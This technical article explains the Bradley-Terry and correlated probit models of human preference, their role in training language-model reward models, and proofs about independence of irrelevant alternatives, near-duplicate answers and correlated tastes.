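# The correlated probit and Bradley-Terry models of human preference

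## The two models and the assumption that separates them

A model of human preference is a formula that fits numbers to recorded choices and uses them to predict further choices. Companies need one when they train a language model on people's judgements of its answers, and they usually choose the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. The correlated probit starts from the same account of how a person chooses, but it also describes how much people differ over each answer and whether those who like one answer tend to like another. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed both models decades before anyone applied them to machines.

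### From a choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to train a language model on human preferences. Developers first tune a model already trained on large amounts of text, using example answers that people wrote. Next they show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives a numerical score to any answer to any prompt, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

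One comparison that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, will do to show the arithmetic. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a model from Google, answered with the name of Jacob Zuma, a former president; OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Now suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a half-trained reward model scores the two answers 0.2 and 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a person prefers the second answer is the logistic function of the difference, $\sigma(0.5)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. That comes to 62 percent. The penalty on the network is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person really made, here 0.47, and each training step adjusts the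 network so as to widen the gap between the scores. Once the gap reaches 2, the probability stands at 88 percent and the penalty has fallen to 0.13. Over $N$ recorded comparisons the training loss is the average of these penalties,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_t, y_t^{w}) - r(x_t, y_t^{l})\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model, $x_t$ the prompt, $y_t^{w}$ the answer the person chose and $y_t^{l}$ the one the person turned down.

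In the last stage, the developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer about South Africa, a reward gap of 2 makes the Ramaphosa answer about 7 times as likely as the other at $\tau = 1$, and about 55 times as likely at $\tau = 0.5$. Errors in the scores therefore directly affect what the language model writes. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, omits the separate reward model but fits the same Bradley-Terry formula, using the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward.

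The loss does not include who made each choice. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula implicitly assumes that all annotators, the people making the comparisons, share a single preference mechanism.

### Random utilities and the logistic curve

Deriving the logistic curve from a random utility model shows what Bradley-Terry assumes about people. In a random utility model, each chooser has a vector $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ of utilities for $n$ options, and this vector varies across the population. A chooser who faces a set $R$ of options picks the one with the highest utility, so $P(i \mid R)$, the probability of choosing $i$ from $R$, is the share of the population for whom $X_i$ is the largest utility in $R$. Each chooser is perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from which chooser is drawn from the population. (It can also be read as fluctuation in one person's judgement;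 for one choice at a time the mathematics is the same.) *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models by treating a prompt together with a response as one option, so that a single vector covers a person's utilities for answers to many different prompts.

Train (2009), in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, splits each utility $X_i$ into a part $s_i$ that the researcher can describe and a remainder $\varepsilon_i$ that the researcher treats as random, so that $X_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$. The logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger choice sets, comes from assuming that the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and that each follows a Gumbel distribution. This distribution is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and its cumulative distribution function is $F(c) = \exp(-e^{-c})$.

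Two properties of the Gumbel distribution, which Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, singles out, then do all the work. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is again Gumbel, and the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve. To see the first, multiply together the distribution functions of all the rivals of option $i$:

$$\prod_{j \in R,\; j\neq i} \exp\big(-e^{-(c-s_j)}\big)=\exp\big(-e^{-(c-m)}\big),\qquad m=\log\sum_{j\in R,\; j\neq i}e^{s_j}.$$

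The best of the rivals thus behaves like a single option with score $m$. Option $i$ wins when its utility exceeds that of the best rival, which by the second property happens with probability $\sigma(s_i - m)$. Writing this out gives the logit formula,

$$P(i \mid R) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j}}.$$

With only two options in $R$ the formula reduces to $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, which is Bradley-Terry, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is simply the score of the option $(x,y)$. Train credits the economist Daniel McFadden with the converse, in 1974: the logit formula implies Gumbel utilities. (The converse holds for noise that is independent across options and has the same shape for each.)

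Bradley-Terry allows people to disagree, but it assumes that their disagreement has no pattern. Opinions have the same spread around every option's score, and how much a person likes one option carries no information about how much they like another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues put the point more strongly, describing it as a collapse of all human preferences into one universal utility function. That fairly describes how developers use the scores, but it is a less accurate description of the model itself, which allows individual preferences to vary around those scores.

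### The correlated probit

The correlated probit keeps the chooser who picks the highest utility and replaces the independent Gumbel terms with a joint normal distribution, $X \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$. The mean vector $\mu$ holds the population's average utility for each option. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds a variance $\Sigma_{ii}$ for each option and a covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ for each pair, with no restriction beyond those that every covariance matrix must satisfy. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, introduces the joint normal as the remedy for a gap in the logistic models, which do not capture correlations in the noise. Because the difference between two jointly normal variables is itself normal, the probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ is

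$$P(X_i > X_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For larger choice sets the probability is an integral over several dimensions, and it has no closed form.

A large variance means that an option is divisive. Two jokes can have the same average utility, one because everybody finds it mildly funny and the other because half the audience loves it and half dislikes it. Bradley-Terry gives each joke only a score, so it can't distinguish them, while the probit also gives the second joke a larger variance. The probit's normal curve still represents that audience as one wide spread of opinion rather than two camps. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted the model to people's rankings of sushi, sea urchin came out as very divisive.

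People who like one option tend to like the other if the covariance is positive, and tend not to if it is negative. In the same authors' fit to Netflix film ratings, the correlation was 0.57 between the two volumes of *Kill Bill* and −0.41 between the critics' favourite *Memento* and the blockbuster *Pearl Harbor*.

For a language model the pattern might concern tone. Take two unrelated requests for advice, each with a blunt answer and a gentle one. Suppose that all four answers have the same mean utility and a variance of 1, that the two blunt answers have a correlation of 0.8, that the two gentle ones do too, and that blunt and gentle are uncorrelated. Every choice between two of the answers then splits the population evenly, and Bradley-Terry gives all four the same score. But someone who picks the blunt answer to the first request will pick the blunt answer to the second with probability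 $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(0.8)/\pi$, or about 80 percent. With independent utilities the figure would stay at 50. This is the practical attraction of the correlated model: one choice becomes evidence about the next, even on a different subject. (Learning the correlations in the first place is another matter, since isolated pairwise choices do not reveal them.)

### The zero and the unit of utility

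Choices do not determine $X$ completely, because they depend only on differences between utilities, and the overall scale of those differences is arbitrary. Adding 3 units to a chooser's utility for every option would not change any choice, and neither would doubling all the utilities. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, traces the model's identification problems to these two facts. The amount added may even vary from person to person, so choices alone cannot distinguish someone who likes everything from someone who likes nothing.

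To get a unique answer one has to fix a convention. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues subtract from each person's utilities that person's average over the $n$ options, and then set the overall scale, which gives

$$\sum_i \mu_i = 0, \qquad \sum_j \Sigma_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \operatorname{tr}\Sigma = n.$$

Because of the subtraction, the means sum to zero, and so does each row of $\Sigma$. The trace condition fixes the sum of the diagonal entries so that the average variance is 1. $\Sigma$ is also assumed to have rank $n-1$, which means that the subtraction removes one dimension of variation and leaves the rest.

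This convention changes how one should read the matrix. In the example with four pieces of advice, it leaves each variance at 1 and every choice probability unchanged, but it lowers the correlation between like answers from 0.8 to 0.64 and the correlation between blunt and gentle answers from 0 to −0.82. Even $n$ independent options of equal variance end up with a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.5 for three options. A negative entry therefore means that people who place one option above their own average tend to place the other below it. Choices cannot show whether they dislike the other option in any absolute sense.

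The convention also determines how many free parameters each model has. Before normalisation, the correlated probit has $n(n+3)/2$ parameters: $n$ in the vector $\mu$ and $n(n+1)/2$ in the symmetric matrix $\Sigma$. Bunch shows that $n+2$ of these cannot be estimated: one among the means, $n$ in the covariance matrix and one for the scale. That leaves $n(n+1)/2 - 2$. Bradley-Terry has $n$ scores, of which $n-1$ are free, because adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Its scale needs no further normalisation, because the Gumbel distribution's variance of $\pi^2/6$ already fixes it.

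| Number of options | Free parameters in Bradley-Terry | Free parameters in the correlated probit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 53 |
| 100 | 99 | 5,048 |

With two options there is only one probability to explain, and either model can match it exactly. Bunch cites a 1982 study of travel choices in which Johnson and Hensher mistakenly assumed that a two-option probit had a free covariance parameter. Even a plausible number of parameters may be impossible to recover from any amount of data, as was the case with a normalisation in Daganzo's 1979 book. Horowitz and colleagues used that normalisation in a simulation study before Dansie pointed out the fault in 1985.

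Giving each option its own variance while keeping the utilities independent cannot always replace correlations. With three options, this approach uses three variances, as many covariance parameters as choices can support before the scale is fixed. But in an example from Bunch, matching the fitted model would require a variance of −0.4. The differences $X_1 - X_3$ and $X_2 - X_3$ both contain $X_3$, so they must be positively correlated if the utilities are independent. In Bunch's example they are negatively correlated, as they would be if option 3 were a compromise between the other two.

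### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The assumption that separates the models has a formal version, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the sense that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave it in 1959, it is a condition on choice probabilities. For any two options $i$ and $j$, and any two choice sets $R$ and $R'$ that contain both,

$$\frac{P(i \mid R)}{P(j \mid R)} = \frac{P(i \mid R')}{P(j \mid R')}.$$

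The logit satisfies the condition because the sum in the denominator cancels when one choice probability is divided by another, leaving $e^{s_i - s_j}$ regardless of the other options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note, citing Luce, that it is the only random utility model that does. Under the logit, a new option must therefore take choosers from all existing options in equal proportion, however closely it resembles one of them. Under the correlated probit, a new option instead draws mostly people who liked the options it correlates with.

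The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a different condition. His concerns voting rules, which take everyone's rankings and return a ranking for the group. It requires that the group's ordering of $a$ and $b$ depend only on how each individual orders $a$ and $b$, so that voters who change their minds about $c$ cannot alter it. Luce's condition concerns choice probabilities, which Arrow's does not involve, and includes no rule for combining rankings. A population can violate Luce's condition without anyone in it being irrational. In a correlated probit population, every chooser has a fixed ranking, so a new option never reverses anyone's preference between two old ones. It changes only the proportions of first choices, because it appeals to some kinds of people more than others.

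### How little the curve matters

Bradley-Terry and the probit also differ in the shape of their curves, which is logistic for Bradley-Terry and normal for the probit. After rescaling, the curves are nearly the same, with $\Phi(z/1.702)$ staying within 0.0095 of $\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. At a score difference of 1, the logistic curve gives 73.1 percent and the rescaled normal gives 72.2; at 2 they give 88.1 and 88.0, and at 3 they give 95.3 and 96.1. The ratio between them grows in the far tails. At a difference of 5, the weaker option wins 0.67 percent of the time on the logistic curve and 0.17 percent on the normal one, but noticing this would take something like a thousand choices between badly mismatched options.

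Nearly all of the difference between the models comes from $\Sigma$. When the utilities are independent, the models nearly agree with three options too. Suppose one option beats each of two equally good rivals 75 percent of the time. Against both rivals at once, the logit gives it exactly a 60 percent chance of being chosen, and independent normal utilities of equal variance give it 62 percent, a small violation of IIA. If the two rivals are near-copies of each other, a correlated probit with the same pairwise probabilities gives it almost 75 percent.

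### Origins

The normal model dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item a person compares produces a normally distributed response, and that the person picks the item with the larger response at that moment. The general form of Thurstone's law includes a correlation term, but the commonly used version drops it. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 Luce derived the same formula for choice sets of any size from the independence condition, without assuming underlying utilities.

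McFadden connected these ideas in the early 1970s by showing how the formula follows from the assumption that people maximise utility. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden later credited work in psychology by Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce. An early application forecast demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it existed. McFadden won a Nobel prize for the theory in 2000.

A few years after McFadden's logit, Hausman and Wise (1978) reintroduced correlation in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*. They granted that the logit's computational simplicity was attractive but called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Their probit let the random parts of utility correlate and, as a by-product, let tastes vary from person to person. They tried it on commuters to central Washington, D.C., who had three ways of travelling, and its predictions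 differed substantially from the logit's. They thought it was quite feasible to extend the model to four or five options, but in 1991 Bunch was still writing of simulation methods that might lead to practical programs for more than four.

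## Proofs about choices among three or more options

The economist Gerard Debreu had already made Hausman and Wise's 1978 complaint in 1960, a year after Luce's book introduced his axiom. Debreu imagined a listener choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony, and then added a second recording of the symphony under a different conductor. Later writers replaced the recordings with a car and two buses, and the example is now known as the red bus/blue bus problem.

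### A car and two buses

Suppose that commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in its paint. When offered just two options, commuters also split evenly between the car and the blue bus, and between the two buses. Since every pair is a tie, the logit must give all three options the same score, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each. Adding the blue bus therefore lowers the predicted share of commuters who drive from a half to a third, even though it only duplicates the red bus in another color.

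Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works through the same case for any starting odds. If the odds of the car against the red bus are $r$, then under IIA the car's share falls from $r/(1+r)$ to $r/(r+2)$ when the blue bus becomes an option. With $k$ identical buses the car's share is $r/(r+k)$, so a car that is evenly matched with one bus would have a 10 percent share against nine. Betancourt adds that some loss would be reasonable if the second bus shortened the wait or opened up more seats. The objection to the logit depends on the two buses offering exactly the same journey.

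In the correlated probit, let the three utilities have equal means and variances of 1. Let the two buses' utilities have correlation $\rho$, and let the car's utility be uncorrelated with both. Every pair is still a tie, whatever the value of $\rho$. The car wins the three-way choice when $X_{\text{car}} - X_{\text{red}}$ and $X_{\text{car}} - X_{\text{blue}}$ are both positive. Each difference has a variance of 2. Their covariance is $1 + \rho$, where 1 is the variance of the car's utility and $\rho$ is the covariance of the buses' utilities. The correlation between the two differences is therefore $(1+\rho)/2$.

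What remains is the probability that two correlated normal variables with zero means are both positive. Imagine each commuter as a point in a plane, with the axes rescaled so that the points form a round cloud centred on the origin. The commuters who prefer the car to the red bus lie on one side of a line through the origin, and those who prefer it to the blue bus lie on one side of another such line. Those who prefer the car to both fill a wedge between the lines. If the differences have correlation $r$, the wedge has an angle of $\pi/2 + \arcsin r$, and since the cloud looks the same in every direction, the wedge's share of the commuters is its angle divided by $2\pi$. (Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the same picture for unequal means, with six slices of the plane for the six possible rankings of three options.) The car's share is thus

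$$P(\text{car} \mid \text{car, red, blue}) = \frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right).$$

| Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus | Odds of car against red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 30.8% | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 42.8% | 28.6% | 1.50 |
| 0.99 | 48.4% | 25.8% | 1.88 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 2.00 |

IIA requires the odds in the last column to be 1 in every row, since they are 1 when the car and the red bus are the only options. They are 1 only when the buses are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 1, the blue bus takes riders only from the red bus, as common sense suggests. At −1, people who like one bus dislike the other, so together the buses appeal to a wide range of people and the car loses more riders than under the logit.

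Even at a correlation of 0.99, the car's share is still 1.6 percentage points below one half. Some commuters are nearly indifferent between driving and taking a bus, so a slight difference between the two buses can lead them to prefer one bus to the car but not the other. In this model, then, a near-duplicate takes only a few choices from unrelated options.

Unequal variances also break IIA, even when the utilities are independent. If the car's utility has a variance of 4 and each bus's has a variance of 1, the car still ties with each bus in a pair, but it gets 40 percent of the three-way choices. A divisive option does well against several others because the people who like it rank it first, and being ranked last by everyone else hurts it no more than being ranked second.

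### Near-duplicate answers

Two answers from a language model to the same question often differ only in wording, much as the red and blue buses differ only in colour. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model guesses a person's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". If half of the population loves dogs and half loves cats, a logit with equal scores gives "dog" half of the choices when the only alternative is "cat", but a third once "feline" is added. The paper contrasts this with a model that has two types of people, each indifferent among the answers that suit their type. In that model "dog" keeps its half, and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each, as in the last row of the table above.

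Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences over text cannot satisfy IIA, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. They argue this without an experiment, from the premise that a reader doesn't care which of two equivalent wordings appears. Recorded choices of other kinds often violate IIA as well. They write that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual procedure, where people see only two answers at a time. It becomes serious when a reward model learns from choices among four answers, several of them alike.

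Problems can also arise when annotators compare only two answers at a time. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call answers approximate clones if they are close by some measure of distance and every annotator values them about equally. An example is an answer and a copy of it with an adjective replaced by a synonym. They prove that adding an approximate clone to the dataset can significantly change the rewards that the standard Bradley-Terry fit assigns to the other answers.

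Adding a near-copy of one answer can change how Bradley-Terry ranks the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a request for advice has four answers: a good blunt one, a good gentle one, a poor blunt one and a poor gentle one. Each good answer beats the poor answer of the same tone 80 percent of the time, because only the quality differs. It beats the poor answer of the other tone just 60 percent of the time, because some people then choose by tone. The two good answers tie with each other. If the data contain every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the answers by their average win rate, so the two good answers get the same score, with an average of 63 percent each. Adding a near-copy of the poor blunt answer raises the good blunt answer's average to 67.5 percent and lowers the good gentle answer's to 62.5. Bradley-Terry now scores the good blunt answer higher than the good gentle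 one, although people still choose between them equally often.

If one set of scores could reproduce all the pairwise probabilities, the extra answer would add comparisons without shifting the scores. The harm comes from fitting a single score per answer to people who disagree systematically. Procaccia and colleagues propose keeping the single score but giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. In a case study with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding clones changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

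### Which models satisfy IIA

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues state that the logit is the only random utility model that satisfies IIA. Two theorems with different conditions support this claim.

The older one, by Luce, concerns choice probabilities and does not mention utilities at all. Luce's own axiom was that the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls in some smaller subset, times the probability of choosing the option from that subset alone. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out, this is equivalent to the condition on odds, and together with the requirement that no option in a pair ever has zero probability it forces the logit formula. The proof is short. Pick any option $o$ as a yardstick and give every other option the score

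$$s_i = \log \frac{P(i \mid \{i,o\})}{P(o \mid \{i,o\})}.$$

By IIA, the odds of $i$ against $o$ are $e^{s_i}$ in every choice set that contains both. In a set that contains $i$, $j$ and $o$, the odds of $i$ against $j$ are therefore $e^{s_i - s_j}$, and by IIA they are the same in sets without $o$. So the probabilities in any set are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and since they sum to 1, they follow the logit formula.

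This also makes IIA convenient. Betancourt points out that once the odds are known for the full set of options, the probabilities for any smaller set can be calculated without going back to the utilities, and that data from many choice sets can be combined easily. Under IIA, adding an option takes only one new number, while a correlated probit also needs the new option's covariances with all the others.

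The second theorem identifies which utilities can produce the logit formula. In 1974 McFadden proved the converse, that the logit formula implies Gumbel noise, using an extra technical assumption about the noise. Yellott (1977) removed that assumption in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Suppose that each utility is a fixed score plus noise, that the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for all of them, and that IIA holds for choices among three options whatever their scores. Then the noise must be Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale. IIA has to hold for all scores because any independent noise with a common continuous distribution splits choices evenly among three equally good options. This is why the normal model in the table agrees with the logit at a correlation of zero.

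Choices between pairs are not enough to single out the Gumbel distribution. For pairs, Bradley-Terry requires only that the difference of two noise terms be logistic, and a construction by the statistician R. G. Laha shows that noise very different from Gumbel noise can have logistic differences. Let $c(t)$ be the characteristic function of the noise, which is the Fourier transform of its distribution. The difference between two noise terms has the transform $c(t)\,c(-t)$, which equals the squared magnitude of $c(t)$ and so doesn't determine its phase. With three options, the two differences that decide a choice have the joint transform $c(s)\,c(t)\,c(-s-t)$, which also fixes how the phases at $s$, $t$ and $s+t$ are related. If two noise distributions give the same joint transform, the ratio $h$ of their characteristic functions satisfies $h(s)h(t) = h(s+t)$. The only admissible solutions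 are $h(t) = e^{ibt}$, so the two distributions differ only by a shift of $b$.

Laha's alternative has little practical importance. Its formula fills a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. The independence condition matters more. Adding the same random amount to all of a person's utilities changes no choice, but in a logit population it makes the utilities correlated and no longer Gumbel. Without independence, Yellott writes, "there is no hope of identifying their distribution" from choices. Xu and colleagues omit this condition when they state the converse. Dagsvik (2014), in *What independent random utility representations are equivalent to the IIA assumption?*, keeps independence but drops the requirement that utility be a score plus noise. If there are infinitely many possible options, this allows only one further change, which is to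 apply the same increasing function to all the utilities, and that leaves everyone's ranking intact.

Yellott also showed that a weaker condition leads to the same conclusion. If a person chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and then among $k$ identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not depend on $k$. Among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. But the result assumes that each cup gets its own independent draw of utility, so a person could like one cup of coffee and dislike nine identical ones. This flaw doesn't affect the probabilities when every drink is copied equally often, but copying only the coffee makes coffee more likely to be chosen, as in the bus example.

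### Two camps that each obey IIA

The logit formula also fails for a population in which each person follows it but people's scores differ, so a developer can't fix it just by removing duplicates like those in the bus example. Suppose a population has two camps of equal size. Each person in the first camp chooses among $X$, $X'$ and $Y$ in proportion to the weights 10, 10 and 1, and each person in the second in proportion to 1, 1 and 10, where a weight is the exponential of a score. A population like this, in which groups or individuals each follow a logit with their own scores, is called a mixed logit.

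| Choice set | Option | First camp | Second camp | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$, $Y$ | $X$ | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| | $Y$ | 9.1% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| $X$, $X'$, $Y$ | $X$ | 47.6% | 8.3% | 28.0% |
| | $X'$ | 47.6% | 8.3% | 28.0% |
| | $Y$ | 4.8% | 83.3% | 44.0% |

Within each camp the odds of $X$ against $Y$ are the same in both choice sets, 10 in the first camp and 0.1 in the second. In the whole population they are 1 in the pair and about 0.64 in the triple. The odds fall because $X'$ takes nearly half of $X$'s support in the first camp, where most of that support is, but takes little of $Y$'s support in the second. Betancourt explains this algebraically. Two logit probabilities for the same person have a common denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other, but each camp has its own denominator, and these do not cancel after averaging.

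$X$ and $X'$ could be as different as a blunt answer and a funny one, as long as the same people like both. The effect is larger when the camps disagree more strongly. With weights of 2 and 1 in place of 10 and 1, $Y$ would get 35 percent of the three-way choices, close to the third that the logit predicts. With weights of 100 and 1, it would get 49 percent. In each case, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to this population's pairwise choices gives all three options equal scores.

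Mixing the camps makes the utilities correlated across the population, even though each person's noise is independent, because a person's camp affects several utilities at once. With weights of 10 and 1, $X$ and $X'$ have a correlation of 0.45, and $Y$ has a correlation of −0.45 with each.

The correlated probit can represent these correlations, but not the two separate groups. With the same means and covariances as the mixture, it gives $Y$ 40 percent of the three-way choices, which is closer to the true 44 percent than the logit's 33 percent. A probit fitted to the choices themselves could match the 44 percent with a higher correlation, but its covariances would then differ from the population's.

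### What the logit assumes about people

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues claim that IIA posits one underlying utility function for all users of a language model. Economists have described the logit in similar terms. *Modeling Heterogeneity*, a set of lecture slides on discrete choice, lists among the logit's limitations that fundamental tastes are the same across all individuals.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Xu and colleagues describe a logit population choosing recipes for dinner. Each recipe has a nominal desirability shared by everyone, plus a private deviation for each person. Nothing limits how much these people disagree. If two recipes have equal nominal desirability, half of the population prefers each one, and two people picked at random agree only half the time. With many such recipes, hardly any two people would rank them all in the same order. The population shares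 a set of averages, and it would be odd to call these a universal utility function when they may describe nobody's preferences.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also make a narrower claim, which is correct. If a person has not yet made a choice involving an option, the logit assigns that option the same average utility whatever the person has chosen elsewhere. A man who likes one chilli dish is no more likely than his neighbour to enjoy the next. The model therefore excludes tastes that extend across options, such as vegetarianism, a dislike of spice, conservative or liberal leanings, or a preference for blunt advice. This is hard to believe of people, and it is a different mistake from assuming that everyone agrees.

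The logit formula is also consistent with everyone having the same utility function and applying it with fresh random error on each occasion. The two interpretations make different predictions only when the same person chooses more than once. If a person is offered the same pair again and the two options have equal scores, someone with a stable private deviation will always repeat their first choice, while someone who makes fresh errors will repeat it half the time. The two interpretations can't be distinguished using data with only one choice per person, so the formula alone doesn't justify the claim that everyone has the same utility function.

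The independence of the Gumbel utilities rules out patterned disagreement, but IIA, as a property of the population's choice frequencies, doesn't quite do so. Suppose all 24 rankings of four options $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are equally common. Every choice set then splits evenly, so IIA holds. Now suppose we change the rankings of people who have $a$ and $b$ in their first two places, so that those who prefer $a$ to $b$ all prefer $c$ to $d$, and those who prefer $b$ to $a$ all prefer $d$ to $c$. Their choices stay the same whenever $a$ or $b$ is on offer, and the changes between $c$ and $d$ cancel out. Suppose we also change the rankings of people who have $c$ and $d$ in their first two places, so that those who prefer $c$ to $d$ all prefer $a$ to $b$, and those who prefer $d$ to $c$ all prefer $b$ to $a$. Every choice set still splits evenly, so IIA still holds, yet someone who prefers $a$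 to $b$ now prefers $c$ to $d$ with probability two thirds. The example is contrived, but it shows that a dataset could pass every test of IIA on aggregate frequencies even if people's preferences between some options partly predicted their preferences between others.

A result of Luce's from 1959 makes the logit look even stranger as an account of stable tastes. Suppose that people choose their favourite option according to a logit with weights 2, 1 and 1, and that we then ask for their least favourite. When only the first two options are on offer, the odds that people pick the first rather than the second as the worst are 1 to 2. When all three are on offer, those odds are 1 to 2.5. So people with the same utilities obey IIA when they pick the best option but violate it when they pick the worst. Yellott traces this to the Gumbel distribution's longer right tail, which becomes a longer left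 tail when the utilities are reversed. The probit has no such asymmetry. Reversing the sign of normal utilities gives normal utilities with the means reversed and the same covariance matrix, so choices of the worst option in a correlated probit population also follow a correlated probit.

### From one choice to the next

Covariance also determines how much one choice reveals about the next. Suppose that a person chooses first between $i$ and $j$ and later between $k$ and $l$, and that all four utilities have the same mean. The first choice depends on the sign of $X_i - X_j$ and the second on the sign of $X_k - X_l$. The correlation between these two differences is

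$$r = \frac{\Sigma_{ik} - \Sigma_{il} - \Sigma_{jk} + \Sigma_{jl}}{\sqrt{(\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij})(\Sigma_{kk}+\Sigma_{ll}-2\Sigma_{kl})}}.$$

The second choice agrees with the first if the person picks $i$ and then $k$, or $j$ and then $l$. In the picture of the round cloud, these are two opposite wedges of equal size, so the probability of agreement is twice that of one wedge:

$$P(\text{agreement}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

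This gives the 80 percent for the two blunt answers, where $r = 0.8$. A correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of agreement to only 60 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 67 percent. Reaching 90 percent requires a correlation of about 0.95. A single choice is weak evidence because it shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

Further choices in the same direction strengthen the prediction. When a person chooses between a blunt and a gentle answer to each of three requests, and the differences for any two requests have a correlation of 0.8, someone who picks the blunt answer the first two times has an 87 percent probability of picking it the third time. After one blunt choice and one gentle one, the probability returns to 50 percent.

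Under the logit, two such choices always agree with probability one half if the pairs have no option in common, because the four utilities are independent. If the pairs do share an option, the choices are related. Someone who prefers $i$ to $j$ probably has a high utility for $i$, and with equal scores will prefer $i$ to a third option with probability two thirds. (The formula above gives the same figure for independent normal utilities, since $r$ is then one half.) So under the logit, one of a person's choices can help predict another only if the same option appears in both. In a language model's data, each option is an answer to a particular prompt, so choices on different prompts have no option in common.

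The gain is easier to see when there is a clear majority. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first answer in each of two unrelated pairs, and the differences again have a correlation of 0.8. Someone who sided with the majority on the first pair has an 87 percent chance of doing so on the second. Someone who sided with the minority has about a 30 percent chance of siding with the majority on the second, so the best guess is that they will choose the answer most people reject. Bradley-Terry gives 70 percent in both cases.

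These predictions require a person's utilities to be stable. If the covariance reflects passing moods, a choice made on Monday is poor evidence about one made on Friday, however large the entries in $\Sigma$. Whoever makes the prediction must also know that the first choice came from the same person, so someone must keep a record of who chose what.

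## Proofs about pairwise choices: what each model can and cannot express

Correlated tastes can also affect choices between two options, even when the data don't record who made each choice. Two options with the same average utility tie whatever the correlation, but if one is better on average, the correlation helps determine the size of its majority.

### The distance between two options

The probit's pairwise formula comes from standardising the normal difference $X_i - X_j$, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With $d_{ij}$ for that standard deviation, the formula is

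$$P(X_i > X_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{d_{ij}}\right),\qquad d_{ij}=\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij}}.$$

The standard deviation $d_{ij}$ works as a distance between the options. It is small when people who like one option like the other about as much, and large when the two appeal to different people.

Similar options are therefore easier to rank. If the means differ by 0.1, the better option wins 54 percent of the time at a distance of 1, 84 percent at a distance of 0.1 and 98 percent at a distance of 0.05. If two drafts of an answer are identical except for one spelling mistake, almost everyone will pick the correct draft, but fixing the mistake will hardly change how many people prefer that answer to one written in a quite different tone.

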